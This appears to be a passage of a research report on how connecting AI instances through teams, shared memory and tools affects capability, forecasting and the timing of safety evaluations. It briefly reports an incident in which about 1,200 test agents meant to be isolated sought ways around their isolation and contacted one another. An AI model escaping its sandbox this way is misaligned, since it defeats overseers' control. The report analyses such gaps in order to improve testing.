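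How much else OpenAI learned from them is in dispute. Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had taken up their approach after hearing of their progress. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release, though it can't rule out that anonymized data from their use of its products helped improve its models. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the approaches appeared to be different, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*. But according to Scientific American, Bubeck said that only the Euler proof used totally different means, and that the Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the pair's.

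Buckmaster and Alpöge's November proof addresses the problem without an outside force, which, by Liu's account, mathematicians expected to be much harder than the version with one. It relied heavily on AI and came with about 600,000 lines of Lean. The paper lists two people, but we can't tell from that how many agents worked on the proof. So even if the proof holds, it isn't evidence that a single instance could have done the same.

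### Smaller groups of mathematical agents

Anthropic used a much smaller group in its work on the Riemann hypothesis in August 2026. The hypothesis, which was still open then, is that certain points of a function all lie on one line. A staff member with no mathematical training asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt a proof. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) reports that the model generated more than 600 ideas, coordinated about 60 subagents and wrote about 31 million tokens. It proved that more than 66 percent of the points lie on the line, but not that all of them do. The previous record, from 2020, was about 42 percent.

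OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents wrote about 4,000 times as many tokens as Claude and its subagents, which together wrote only as much as two or three average members of OpenAI's group. At the same pace, one agent could have matched the Claude group's output in about ten days. Running one agent alone as a baseline would therefore have been practical, and it would have shown whether dividing the work among 60 subagents added anything beyond speed.

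Liu compares models working alone with agent systems that Liu and collaborators built. One system, Danus, works like a research group whose members share a network of verified facts, each linked to the facts it depends on. GPT-5.5 Pro alone failed to solve a combinatorics problem that Danus, running on GPT-5.5, solved in about five days. A successor, Pharos, running on GPT-6 Astra, found a new proof of a known theorem in algebraic geometry in 20 hours without human help. The same model had earlier found no new proof when guided by an expert.

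These cases include a solo attempt for comparison, but Liu selected them as representative successes, and a group that works for days uses far more compute than a model answering a prompt. Another of Liu's examples suggests that a large group is sometimes unnecessary. Rethlas only alternates between one agent that writes proofs and one that checks them, so its main addition to a single model is the checker. It produced a correct proof in 44 minutes on a problem where GPT-5.5 Pro's proof had been wrong.

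Anthropic's commercial research assistant runs several instances in parallel. It outperformed a single instance of Claude Opus 4 by 90.2 percent on an internal test, but Epoch AI notes that it used 3.75 times as many tokens. Part of the gain may have come from the extra tokens.

Without a good verifier, a group can also produce more than anyone can use. Gusev and Bernal Neira gave groups of ordinary coding agents a research area and access to papers and software, and told them to keep making useful progress. A fresh agent reviewed every result. Within weeks, the agents had written research notes, paper drafts and formal proofs in five areas of optimization and physical science. The two researchers found no major scientific error in the part they checked, but estimated that a full review would take them months. Adding more agents to such a project would produce more unchecked results but might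 not produce more established knowledge.

### Software built by teams of agents

Programs are easier to check than research papers because a computer can run them. In early 2026, Carlini, an Anthropic researcher, used this to build a compiler, a program that translates code written by people into instructions for a processor. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 instances of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 100,000 lines of code in two weeks. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions and 140 million output tokens, and cost just under $20,000. The compiler could compile the Linux operating system for three types of processor, and it passed 99 percent of the tests in most standard compiler test suites.

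The agents had very few connections. They had no manager and couldn't send each other messages. Each worked on its own copy of the program and merged its changes into a shared version. Before starting a task, an agent wrote a small file to claim it, and if two agents claimed the same task, the software made the second agent choose another task. The agents kept notes on progress and failed approaches because every new session started with an empty context.

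This worked well while there were hundreds of separate tests to fix, but it stopped working when the agents turned to Linux, which is effectively one enormous test. All 16 hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes, so the team did no better than a single agent.

Carlini solved this with a new test harness that compiled most of Linux's files, chosen at random, with GCC, an established compiler, and the rest with the agents' compiler. If Linux then failed to run, the bug was in the files that the agents' compiler had handled. Each agent received a different selection of files and so found different bugs. Some bugs appeared only when the agents' compiler handled two particular files together, and finding those required another method.

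The episode illustrates Amdahl's law. The agents, the model and the links among them stayed the same, but the team went from useless to productive once a better test let it divide the work. Someone who saw only the team's progress on Linux might have wrongly attributed the sudden gain to connecting the agents.

The clearest benefit of the team is speed. Sixteen agents working for two weeks do 32 weeks of work, so one agent running in the same loop and keeping the same notes might have built a similar compiler in about seven months. It might have finished even sooner, since it would have had no teammates to overwrite its changes. Carlini does not report trying a single agent with the same budget.

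Improvements in the model seem to have mattered more for what was possible. Carlini had used the same project to test the whole Claude 4 series. Earlier Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project. Even Opus 4.6 reached a limit. Its compiler generated less efficient code than GCC does with all optimizations turned off, and new features often broke old ones despite Carlini's efforts to fix this.

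Cursor, which makes a code editor with AI agents, ran a larger project in which hundreds of agents spent close to a week building a web browser from scratch and wrote more than a million lines of code. In another project, agents took over three weeks to move Cursor's own software to a different framework, adding 266,000 lines and deleting 193,000. The new version passed early automated checks but still needed careful review. Line counts are a poor measure of capability because they include redundant code. Carlini's agents, for example, often wrote code for functions that already existed.

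According to ZenML's *Scaling Multi-Agent Autonomous Coding Systems* (2026), Cursor's agents first coordinated as equals, but this failed. The agents avoided risky work and got stuck waiting for locks, which prevent two agents from changing the same thing at once. Cursor then switched to planners, which create tasks, and workers, which carry them out independently. Carlini's 16 agents had managed with locks and no planner. The two projects differ in too many ways to show at what scale locks stop working, but the contrast fits Gunther's version of Amdahl's law, in which the overhead of keeping workers consistent grows with the number of pairs of workers.

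Cursor had also tried a single agent on the browser, and Plushcap's *Towards self-driving codebases*, a summary of the company's account, says that the task overwhelmed the agent. This is closer to a test of reach than anything from the compiler project. But a single agent that loses track of a large project has not used as many tokens as hundreds of agents use in a week. A better baseline would run one agent in a loop like Carlini's, with fresh sessions, written notes and a planner to break up the work, until it had used the same number of tokens.

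### Agents that made contact on their own

People had planned the connections in all of these projects. In the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and the AI hosting company Hugging Face, about 1,200 test agents that were meant to be isolated made contact with one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) judged in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents together reached milestones that a lone agent likely could not have.

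The judgment deserves some weight. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. They spent six days at OpenAI, had access to more than a thousand full transcripts and took no payment from the company. They also thought that even a very long-lived lone agent of similar ability would probably have fallen short. A plausible reason is that an agent that tries something that ends its own run can't use what it learned, but other agents can if the result reaches them.

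Still, this is an expert estimate of what would have happened otherwise, because the incident had no comparison group. The reach test would compare the 1,200 connected agents with 1,200 isolated ones, which would be harder to outperform than a single agent, even a very long-lived one. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in the same tests, and most of them never joined the group, but Wijk and colleagues analyzed only those that did. The rest would have made an imperfect control group anyway, because many of the agents that looked for a way around their isolation had impossible tasks, which gave them different reasons to act from agents with ordinary tasks.

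The investigators also relied on AI classifiers to sort the evidence, because the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, far more than three people could read in six days. The sorting was so unreliable for two categories that the investigators merged them. They had to reconstruct some messages and their times. Errors in the sorting or reconstruction affect the counts most. They matter less for whether the group reached a particular milestone, because the investigators could check that in individual transcripts. But tracing how much each agent contributed to a milestone depends on the same reconstructed record.

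## Consequences for forecasting

Forecasts of AI progress usually extrapolate from past results. Most of these results come from instances working alone, so there are no comparable earlier results for something like OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, which a group of 10,000 agents produced. Whether connecting instances makes a forecast wrong depends on which connections the past results already included.

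### What forecasts extrapolate

One popular record is METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, at which a model is expected to succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

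METR runs each model in a harness with tools, so its trend already includes basic tool use, but the trend leaves out most other connections. METR runs six independent attempts at each task, so a model cannot use in one attempt what it discovered in another. Some of the harnesses METR chooses from, such as Claude Code, can start helper instances, so the data may include a little teamwork.

METR also avoids tasks that people could easily split up. It counts a thousand separate one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A group of agents that solved all of them overnight would therefore not raise the time horizon, though the group might be very valuable to its owner.

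Benchmark scores are less consistent, because developers report some with tools and some without. On Chartography, the chart-reading test, the gain from tools equaled nearly two years of progress, by the rough estimate given earlier. A forecaster who plotted a spring score without tools and a fall score with tools on the same trend line would see a jump caused by the change in test conditions.

Other forecasts start from computing power. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* treats growing compute for training and inference (running the finished model) as the key to AI progress. Messages between agents count as extra inference, but merging existing models or adding a memory store adds almost nothing to training or inference compute.

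| Record | Connections usually included | Connections usually missing |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizons | Tools | Memory shared between runs, large teams |
| Benchmark scores | Tools, in some results | Shared memory, teams |
| Training compute | None | Merging, memory, teams, tools |

### How a new connection breaks a trend

Suppose that time horizons double every four months, close to their recent pace, and that easy teamwork would multiply them by four. The table compares three histories, with horizons in hours.

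| | January | May | September | Next January |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents always work alone | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Teams become cheap in July | 1 | 2 | 16 | 32 |
| Teams in every measurement | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |

In the second history, a forecaster in May expects four hours by September, which is too low by two doublings, or eight months of progress. The next forecast could be too high. Horizons rose eightfold between May and September, and extending that pace gives 128 hours for the following January, four times the true figure. In the third history, teamwork is just as valuable, but the forecast is right every time because teamwork raises all the measurements equally.

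A connection can also improve a little between measurements, which adds to the trend's slope. If better models multiply the horizon by 1.6 every four months and better harnesses multiply it by 1.25, together they double it. The forecast holds as long as both keep improving at these rates. If harnesses stop improving, doubling takes about six months instead of four.

The real trend has sped up without any obvious change in how agents connect. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) puts the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. The forum essay *METR Time Horizons* estimates growth at about threefold a year until 2024 and tenfold a year since then, and predicts that it will slow down again in 2026 or 2027.

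A failed forecast is poor evidence that connecting AI instances or memories caused a capability jump. In January 2026, when the leading model had a time horizon of about five hours, Ajeya Cotra forecast that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. In March, after Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, Cotra called this forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Opus 4.6 had come out only two and a half months after its predecessor.

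The estimate for Opus 4.6 was also very uncertain. Its 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a twelvefold range in which a fourfold gain from teamwork could easily go undetected. METR warns that this set of tasks gives unreliable results above 16 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements, adding open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer.

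Errors in the human completion times matter less for the trend than for individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data with those errors included. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Running connected and unconnected agents on the same tasks would avoid much of this problem, because both results would contain the same errors.

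Equal multiples of the horizon don't represent equal progress either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of two to 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. A shared memory that gave a weak agent the first gain would be a smaller advance than one that gave a strong agent the second.

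A clear break from trend may appear in one measure but not in others. OpenAI's data on perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, recently broke from their trend, while two capability indexes, ECI and MCI, stayed on theirs. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. A gain from teamwork could also depend on how it is measured, since Park and colleagues' teams won when each agent had a full budget and lost when five agents shared one agent's budget.

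### Converting a team's gain into time

A saving in cost can be expressed as time if the cost of a given performance is falling at a known rate. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. Park and colleagues found that separate agents needed 4.9 times as many output tokens to solve as many games as a team of five. If t is the number of years in which prices fall by a factor of 4.9, then 13^t = 4.9, and

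t = ln 4.9 ÷ ln 13 ≈ 0.62 years

By this measure, communication was worth a little over seven months of progress. For teams of three, where the ratio was 3.8, it was worth about six months.

The result depends on which price trend applies. Roodman and Bye's average comes from five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, and prices on ARC-AGI-3 aren't known to follow it. Prices fell more slowly for game puzzles than for mathematics. They also fell fastest just after AI first reached a given score, perhaps because companies can charge a premium until competitors catch up.

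| Price trend | Yearly fall in price | Value of a 4.9-fold saving |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 13-fold | 7.4 months |
| Game puzzles, fast estimate | 10-fold | 8.3 months |
| Game puzzles, slow estimate | 7-fold | 9.8 months |
| Score only just reached | 75-fold | 4.4 months |
| Same score two years later | 4.7-fold | 12.3 months |

The ratio of 4.9 is also as uncertain as the figure of 33 separate agents on which it is based. One more solo success on each of two games would have lowered the token ratio to about 3.1, which converts to a little over five months. With no solo successes on those games, the conversion would have given no finite result.

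The team's advantage is smaller when the target is lower. For results that five separate agents could reach at all, the separate agents needed only 2.1 times as many tokens as the team, equivalent to three and a half months of progress. The advantage also depends on the score used. On the benchmark's official measure, which also rewards using few actions, the best member of a five-agent team averaged 13.6 percent, and the best of five separate agents averaged 8.8 percent. This is a gain of about 50 percent, compared with a nearly fourfold gain in games solved.

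Finally, the conversion treats tokens as money, but Park and colleagues counted only output tokens. Agents in a team also read each other's messages, and the cost of those input tokens would reduce the saving. The comparison is also with the best result from several separate agents. A forecaster who had tracked single attempts would see a larger jump when teams arrived, because it would include the benefit of running more agents.

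A single instance of the newer GPT-6 Astra now succeeds easily at the same games, so connecting the agents only produced early a result that better models would soon have reached anyway. This is consistent with a gain equal to months of model progress, though it doesn't show what a team of GPT-6 Astra agents could do on a harder test. If teams of each new model are seven months ahead of its single instances, the two capability curves run in parallel, and the jump happens only once, when forecasters switch from the single-instance curve to the team curve.

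These gains come from tasks with a reliable score, which many real jobs don't have. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and found none of the designs useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with those that companies measured on their own internal work. At 80 percent reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A seven-month gain on a game may therefore mean a much smaller gain in office work.

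### How often other technologies have jumped

Historical trends give a rough starting estimate of how often jumps happen. AI Impacts examined 38 trends, including the speed of Atlantic crossings, the power of explosives and the strength of chess programs. Twenty trends had at least one jump equal to more than ten years of progress, and 15 had one equal to more than a hundred. In 12 trends, or 32 percent, a hundred-year jump was also robust, meaning that it clearly departed from the earlier trend. Ten events produced all of these robust jumps.

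The 32 percent comes from a sample that is far from random. The researchers searched for likely jumps and asked others to suggest some, so they describe their result as a loose upper bound for similar trends. If only 5 percent of all technological trends had such a jump, but those trends were nine times as likely to attract a researcher's attention, about 32 percent of the trends in the sample would have one.

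Whether jumps are counted per year or per data point affects the estimate even more than the selection does. AI Impacts found about one robust hundred-year jump per thousand years of trend, or about a 0.1 percent chance per year. It also found that 1.4 percent of new data points were such jumps. At that rate, an AI benchmark with 20 new records in a year would have a 25 percent chance of at least one jump that year. Neither number is a good forecast for AI, because hardly any AI test has room for a jump that large. The survey's two AI trends, chess and image recognition, had no jumps of even ten years.

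The individual cases are more useful because some involved connections. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the first transatlantic telegraph cable. Before 1858, a message from New York to London took over a week by ship. The cable could carry 98 words in 16 hours, which for short messages was a jump equal to about 2,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. A ship was still faster for messages of more than about 1,400 words. Total transatlantic bandwidth, which AI Impacts measured from 1956, grew smoothly. A new connection can therefore produce a very large jump on one measure and little or none on another.

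Nonstop flight across the Atlantic shows how gradual improvement can produce a jump. Airplanes had been getting faster and flying farther since 1903, but they couldn't set a speed record for crossing the ocean until they could fly about 1,600 miles. The first airplane to make the crossing, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the fastest liner. Grace similarly points out that anyone watching rockets improve could have predicted how intercontinental missiles would affect the record.

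Teams of agents may follow the same course. Most models not trained for teamwork score lower when developers put them in a complicated team harness, so a record of the best AI scores would not show their progress as team members until teams overtook single agents. A forecaster could anticipate this by tracking team scores while they are still lower.

Jumps also tend to accompany lasting changes in the rate of progress. Grace counted 15 trends whose rate changed sharply, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump, though Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds for AI, the second history in the table of time horizons is too reassuring, because growth would be faster after the jump than before it.

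A one-time jump is hard to distinguish from a change in the pace of growth with only a few data points. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a forum comment on METR's data about Anthropic's models, dprkay (2026) notes that METR's assessment counts against a jump with no change in pace. But a jump when the Mythos models arrived, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier pace, fits the data quite well. A jump followed by faster growth would call for a different forecast than a steady acceleration with no jump.

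### The dispute over gradual and sudden progress

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in the 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds* that AI progress would be gradual. On this view, the world economy will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even this gradual growth would be faster than any in economic history. Christiano's main reason is that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that is already valuable enough to transform the economy.

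If the argument holds for connections, developers will use weak memory stores and clumsy teams of instances as soon as they are worth paying for. Each improvement will then add to a system already in use, and no large overhang can build up. The compiler project fits this view, since each new Claude model got further than the last. Greenblatt's review of 2025 is also consistent with it, since he saw no very large jumps in progress even though developers had greatly expanded reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful results, and had completed several very large training runs.

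Yudkowsky expects a much sharper transition and points to human evolution. Human brains are only a few times the size of chimpanzee brains and have much the same parts, but only humans can build rockets, even crude ones. Earlier versions of an AI system may similarly all be nearly useless for a task because they lack some element. Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, whereas AI developers try to make every version useful.

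Yudkowsky also compares self-improving AI to the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Workers stacked layers of graphite and uranium, and each layer raised k, the average number of new fissions that one fission caused. While k is below one, a single fission leads to a limited chain with an average total of

1 ÷ (1 − k)

In a nuclear reactor, k is the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. A chain started by one fission ends after an average of ten fissions when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99. When k is above one, the reaction keeps growing until something stops it. The builders of Chicago Pile-1 passed that point at the 57th layer, and with k at 1.0006 the reaction doubled about every two minutes. If one improvement to an AI system leads on average to slightly less than one further improvement, a better connection between instances or memories could raise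 that average above one, and improvements would then keep leading to more improvements until something stopped them.

The reactor had a real threshold, but it didn't surprise the builders because they measured the neutrons as the pile grew and calculated in advance which layer would make the reaction self-sustaining. An AI developer would need similar measurements of how much each improvement contributes to the next, which benchmark scores alone do not provide.

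### Parallel copies in models of takeoff

Economists and AI researchers have put this question into equations. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that in some economic models, automated AI research compresses many years of progress into months. Davidson, who also worked on compute-equivalent gain, published one model of AI takeoff in 2023. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions another, the AI Futures Model, and a simplified version by a METR researcher. A basic equation for research of this kind is

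growth rate of software = c × N^λ ÷ A^d

Here N is the number of AI researchers running in parallel, A is the efficiency of AI software, and c is a constant. The exponent λ represents the losses from working in parallel. If λ is 0.5, four times as many copies do research only twice as fast. The exponent d represents diminishing returns, which occur because easy improvements tend to come first.

On a fixed number of chips, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many copies. N therefore rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ − d). Each improvement speeds up the next one if λ is larger than d, while progress slows down if λ is smaller. The point where λ equals d corresponds to the reactor's threshold, and better connections between copies could move research across it by raising λ.

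Suppose d is 0.55 and a million copies are running. With λ at 0.5, they work 1,000 times as fast as one copy. A better way to share results that raised λ to 0.6 would make them about 4,000 times as fast, an immediate fourfold speedup in research. Crossing the threshold would have a much milder effect. Each doubling of software efficiency would raise the growth rate by 3.5 percent instead of lowering it by 3.4 percent. In this example, forecasters would notice the fourfold step long before they noticed the acceleration.

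The need to run experiments would reduce both effects. Extra copies can't make an experiment finish sooner, so Amdahl's law limits how much they can speed up research. The copies also use chips that the experiments need.

Nobody has measured λ for large groups of AI researchers, and a single constant may describe them poorly. The team experiments suggest that the benefit of extra agents depends on the task, the budget and the verifier. If Bertalanič and Fortuna's best case held far beyond the range they tested, a million agents would be equivalent to about 90 independent ones, compared with 1,000 if λ were 0.5. But their law doesn't cover agents that explore different problems, as researchers can.

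If research sped up, a connection would also be equivalent to fewer months of progress. Newsroom America mentions a heavily redacted METR study suggesting that AI may be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. If prices fell 13-fold every six months instead of every year, the saving from Park and colleagues' five-agent teams would equal less than four months of price declines.

### An observation that would separate the views

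Economic output could settle the dispute as Christiano framed it, but only after the transition had begun. An earlier test would measure the performance gap between connected and unconnected systems for each new generation of models. Both systems would need the same model, tasks and total budget, and the tasks would have to get harder as models improved. Testers could then convert each gap into months of progress.

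If progress is gradual, the gap should grow slowly, perhaps from four months to five and then seven, and the weaker teams should already be doing paid work. If it is sudden, the gap should stay close to zero for several generations and then reach a year or more within a single generation, with no useful intermediate system before it. Testers would have to try several team sizes and harnesses each time, since a poor harness could hide a growing gap until a better one revealed it all at once. Park and colleagues tested only one model in their games, so those results provide a single point on this curve.

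## Consequences for when and what to evaluate

If connecting instances can increase capability as much as months of progress would, it can also make a safety test out of date months early. AI companies test their models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a weapon or break into a network, mostly when they train or release a new model. Of the connections examined so far, only merging changes the weights, so a company can add any of the others without producing what it would call a new model.

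### Changes that happen between tests

Suppose a company tests a model in March and finds that it can't break into a well-defended network. In May, the company gives all instances of the model a shared memory. In July it connects them to a network scanner, and in September it lets them message each other. If the company only tests new models, the March result is still its latest in October, although nobody has tested the system that customers are using.

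A system can change as its memory store grows, even when nobody updates anything. In the earlier experiment with agents that operate software through the screen, success on one group of tasks more than tripled as the store grew from 500 runs to 2,000. At 50 new runs a day, that growth would take a month. A test on launch day, when the store is empty, would not detect the improvement.

Often someone other than the developer adds the connection. Customers write their own harnesses and attach their own tools, and anyone who downloads an open model can merge it with another. The developer may never hear about these changes, so it has to allow for them in its tests before release.

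### What triggers a new evaluation

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published safety frameworks, which describe the AI capabilities that would call for stronger safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, regulation in California, New York and the EU has built on such frameworks, so a gap in them could carry over into law.

The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) with two legal texts. These are the EU's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, and California's SB 53, in force since January 2026.

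| Document | What triggers an assessment | Does a new connection count? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A report every three to six months, or sooner for a significantly more capable or riskier model | Not by itself |
| OpenAI | A new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a danger threshold | Yes, if it is significant |
| Google DeepMind | The first external release, then later versions with material new capabilities | Not explicitly |
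| EU Code | Release, then any material change that undermines the earlier risk judgment | Yes, and new tools are a listed example |
| SB 53 | Release of a new or substantially modified frontier model | Only if the developer's own criteria include it |

Of the three companies, OpenAI has the broadest rule. It covers significant new features on an existing model if they make the earlier report "no longer reasonably applicable". It also covers agent systems that substantially extend the frontier of capability, even if only OpenAI's staff use them. A shared memory or a message channel could qualify under either provision. But testing begins only if someone suspects that the feature matters, and nobody would have flagged a connection that produces an unexpected jump.

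Google DeepMind checks later versions of a model for new capabilities after each round of post-training (the training that follows a model's initial training). Adding a memory store that needs no training doesn't trigger this check. The company tries to cover this gap in advance by testing the model with suitable harnesses, extra computing power and other additions, so that the results apply to systems people are likely to build with it. Whether this works depends on how well the testers predict what people will build. The company also monitors models after release.

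Anthropic publishes risk reports on a regular schedule, each covering all its publicly deployed models as of a date up to 30 days before publication. A connection added just after that date could be in use for about seven months before a published report had to take it into account. Anthropic must report earlier if it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. A new connection could lead to such a finding, but the rules on timing don't list one as a reason to reassess a model's risks. The rules do cover any internal model that Anthropic deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research, so in that case coverage depends on how the company uses a model as well as on its weights.

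The EU Code comes closest to treating a connection as an event that itself calls for a new assessment. Its examples of material changes include access to additional tools, more computing at the time of use, and new ways of building the model into other systems. If a company makes such a change deliberately, it has to finish the new assessment before putting the change on the market. Whether a change is material is still a matter of judgment, and the Code doesn't set a threshold for the number of agents or memory entries.

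Under SB 53, a large developer has to publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The law lets each developer decide what counts as substantial and explain how in its own framework, so companies could differ on whether adding shared memory qualifies. Large developers also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use, which could reveal a new internal connection.

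Both laws use the amount of computing used in training to decide which models face the strictest duties. Messages between agents don't add to that amount, so a thousand linked copies of a model below the threshold remain below it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's document on its legal duties, contrasts these thresholds with its Preparedness Framework, which doesn't depend on them. Purely internal systems can also fall outside the laws. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, notes that Europe's rules may not cover the unreleased model that OpenAI blames for the July incident.

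OpenAI has started to tie some safeguards to models' connections. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which the company's stronger models use tools, and of every use of Astra with tools. OpenAI also plans to revise its Preparedness Framework to better reflect the environments models operate in. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. That rule would catch a dangerous training run but not a message channel added to a finished model.

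### What published results say about connected systems

Some developers do report results for connected systems. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 includes results on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. A harness with several agents scored about 87 percent, compared with about 84 percent for a single agent. BrowseComp measures general capability, so this result can't show whether a team would cross a danger threshold that one agent stays below. The gain was also small, but the single agent already did well on this task, and in the game experiments the largest gains from communication came where single agents nearly always failed.

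Tools appear more often, as in the card for Fable 5.1, which gives scores with and without them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rates Astra as critical for cybersecurity because the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "with the right tools and access". That wording applies the rating to the model together with its connections. OpenAI could naturally extend the rating to teams of agents by stating how many it tested, what they shared and how long they ran.

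### How 64 failures can mislead

When a single agent never succeeds at a dangerous task, evaluators usually calculate how high its true success rate could still be. An agent with success rate p fails 64 times in a row with probability (1 − p)^64. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this would happen only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)^64 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/64) ≈ 4.6%

If five independent agents each had that rate, the chance of at least one success would be

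1 − (1 − 0.046)^5 ≈ 21%

Suppose the company requires stronger safeguards for any system that succeeds more than 30 percent of the time. An evaluator could use this calculation to clear five agents for release without running them as a team.

This is the situation on LP85, the game that single agents failed 64 times in Park and colleagues' experiment. Communicating teams of five won 13 of 20 trials, or 65 percent. If their true rate had been 21 percent, they would do that well in about one in 40,000 experiments. LP85 was the most striking of 25 games, but after adjusting for that selection, the odds are still only about one in 1,600.

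Dropping the assumption that the agents succeed or fail independently barely changes the answer. Five agents do best as a team if no two ever succeed in the same trial, and at 4.6 percent each they would then reach 5 × 4.6 = 23 percent. For the team to reach 65 percent, at least one agent must succeed at least 13 percent of the time, nearly three times the 4.6 percent bound.

It was wrong to assume that an agent in a team has the same success rate as an agent alone. The 4.6 percent is a sound estimate for an agent that has to clear every level by itself. An agent that has read how a teammate cleared level three has an easier problem, and the 64 trials did not measure how often it would succeed. The teams also took more actions in total, but a single agent allowed as many actions as a whole team still did far worse.

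More trials of the same kind would have made the evaluator more confident in the wrong answer. After 640 straight failures, the upper bound on the success rate would be about 0.5 percent for one agent and 2.3 percent for five. Partial scores would have been more useful than a record of wins and losses, which would have contained only zeros. At least one of five separate agents usually cleared the first levels of LP85, so single agents were making progress that a team could build on.

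### A design for testing connected systems

A better test varies the connections themselves. With three of them, messages between agents, shared memory and tools, each either on or off, there are eight configurations:

- one agent with no connections
- three configurations with a single connection
- three configurations with two connections
- one configuration with all three

Testing each connection alone shows how much it adds, and testing combinations shows whether one connection makes another more useful, as search did for code in the earlier example. If the full system succeeds much more often than the individual gains would suggest, testers can see which pair is responsible.

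Each of the four configurations with messages also needs a matched-compute baseline. Testers can run one agent with the team's whole budget, and they can calculate best@k from the single-agent trials they already have. The design then has twelve conditions to repeat, made up of eight configurations and four long single-agent runs. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a success rate is below 5 percent takes 59 trials without a success, so the design needs about 700 trials per task.

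The baseline affects what the company should restrict, but not whether a system is too dangerous to release. If a single agent with the same budget does as well as the team, cutting the message channel achieves little, and a limit on total computing would work better. But a team that can break into a hospital's network is equally dangerous to the hospital whether communication or extra computing made that possible.

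Several details can decide the result:

Testers should let each agent run as long as a determined user would, and record results along the way. Teams in the game experiments fell behind at first, so a test stopped at 100,000 tokens per agent would have suggested that communication was harmful.

Testing teams of two, four, eight and 16 instances shows whether the gain from connecting them levels off. If the gain is still growing at 16, the results don't support releasing teams of 100.

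Testers need a full memory store as well as an empty one. They can have agents fill the store by doing practice runs before the test, or they can copy a store that customers have been using and remove the private details.

For a task with several stages, testers should record which stages each agent completes. If different agents regularly complete different stages, sharing could let them complete the whole task together, even if no agent ever finishes it alone.

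The company can then write down the range it has tested, for example up to 16 agents, 5,000 memory entries and a named list of tools. Any change that takes the system outside that range would trigger a new test, whether or not anyone expects the change to matter. This removes the weakness in OpenAI's rule and also covers a memory store that grows with no other change to the system. The first retest can be short, because if the full system with the new connection still makes almost no progress on the dangerous task, the company has little reason to test the other configurations.

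### The objection that there are too many combinations

Testing every combination of three connections is manageable, but real products have many more connections, and no company will test everything its customers might build. Ten optional connections produce 1,024 combinations, which at 59 trials each would take about 60,000 trials for a single task. Large groups are expensive to run even once. At the public prices used earlier, OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run would have cost $6.5 million, and 59 such runs would cost about $380 million.

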